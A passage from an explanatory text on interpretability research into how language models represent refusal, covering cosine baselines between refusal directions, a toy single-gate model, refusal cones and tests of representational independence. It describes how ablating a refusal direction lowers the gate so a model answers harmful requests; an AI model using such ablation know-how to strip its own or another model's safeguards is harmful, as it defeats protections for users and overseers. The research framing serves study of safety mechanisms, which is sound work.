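3. Different components read perpendicular directions.
4. The signals stay separate until the reply.

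The premise about representation can fail because a difference of averages also includes differences in topic, wording and format. These differences can make two directions more alike or less alike than the signals the model uses.

The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. The squares of a unit direction's 4,096 entries add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096, and the direction's cosine with any one axis is a single entry. About 95 per cent of such cosines lie between −0.031 and 0.031. Zhong and Li tested random directions in Llama and Qwen and got six cosines, all smaller than 0.05 in size. By this standard, Khindkar and Povarova's 0.25 is far too large to be due to chance. But real states vary much more along some directions than others, so two unrelated contrasts between prompts could easily be more alike than two random directions.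 A better baseline would use differences between groups of prompts that have nothing to do with refusal.

Even a cosine of exactly zero does not support the third premise. Let **a** and **b** be perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose a single component reads the state **h** with weights **a** + **b**. Its reading is

(**a** + **b**) · **h** = **a** · **h** + **b** · **h**.

Moving the state four units along either **a** or **b** raises the reading by 4. If this reading is the score p in the toy gate, an ordinary request with a score of 1 then reaches 5, and g rises to 0.90. A harmful request with the state 3**a** + 3**b** has a reading of 6 and a g of 0.99. Removing either direction lowers the reading to 3 and g to 0.14, so the model answers. Each direction would pass the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency, although there is only one gate.

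The same component also produces a cone, because any sum of non-negative multiples of **a** and **b** raises its reading unless both multiples are zero. If its weights contained five perpendicular directions, it would respond to every direction in a five-dimensional cone. The cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a single gate for harmful requests.

The fourth premise concerns later layers, where a component can read **a** and write **b**. Researchers can test this premise by moving the state along one direction and measuring whether its position along the other changes later in the network. Wollschläger and colleagues ran this test on the standard refusal direction and a second one they had made perpendicular to it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers, even though the cosine between them was zero.

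They then proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the model's state and the other unchanged at every layer. When they added this requirement to their search, they found several directions that barely affected one another but still controlled refusal. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which supports the view that they contribute separately.

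This is much better evidence for separate routes than a low cosine, but the routes could still meet at one gate. In the example with **a** + **b**, removing **a** need not change **b**, even though both affect the same reading. The researchers also imposed independence only on the first 90 per cent of layers, because imposing it closer to the output constrained the replies too much. Their method therefore allows a shared last stage. They also optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which may have limited how much the mechanisms they found could differ.

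All of these directions concern harmful requests. To test whether different kinds of request share a gate, researchers could shift the model's internal state along the impossibility direction in a middle layer while the model reads a valid request for a curl, and measure the state's position along the safety-refusal direction in later layers. If that position rises, they could hold it at its original value and see whether the model still declines. If the model answers instead, the two kinds of refusal share that later state. If the position never changes, researchers would still have to check other late states that control the reply, because both kinds of refusal could depend on one of those.
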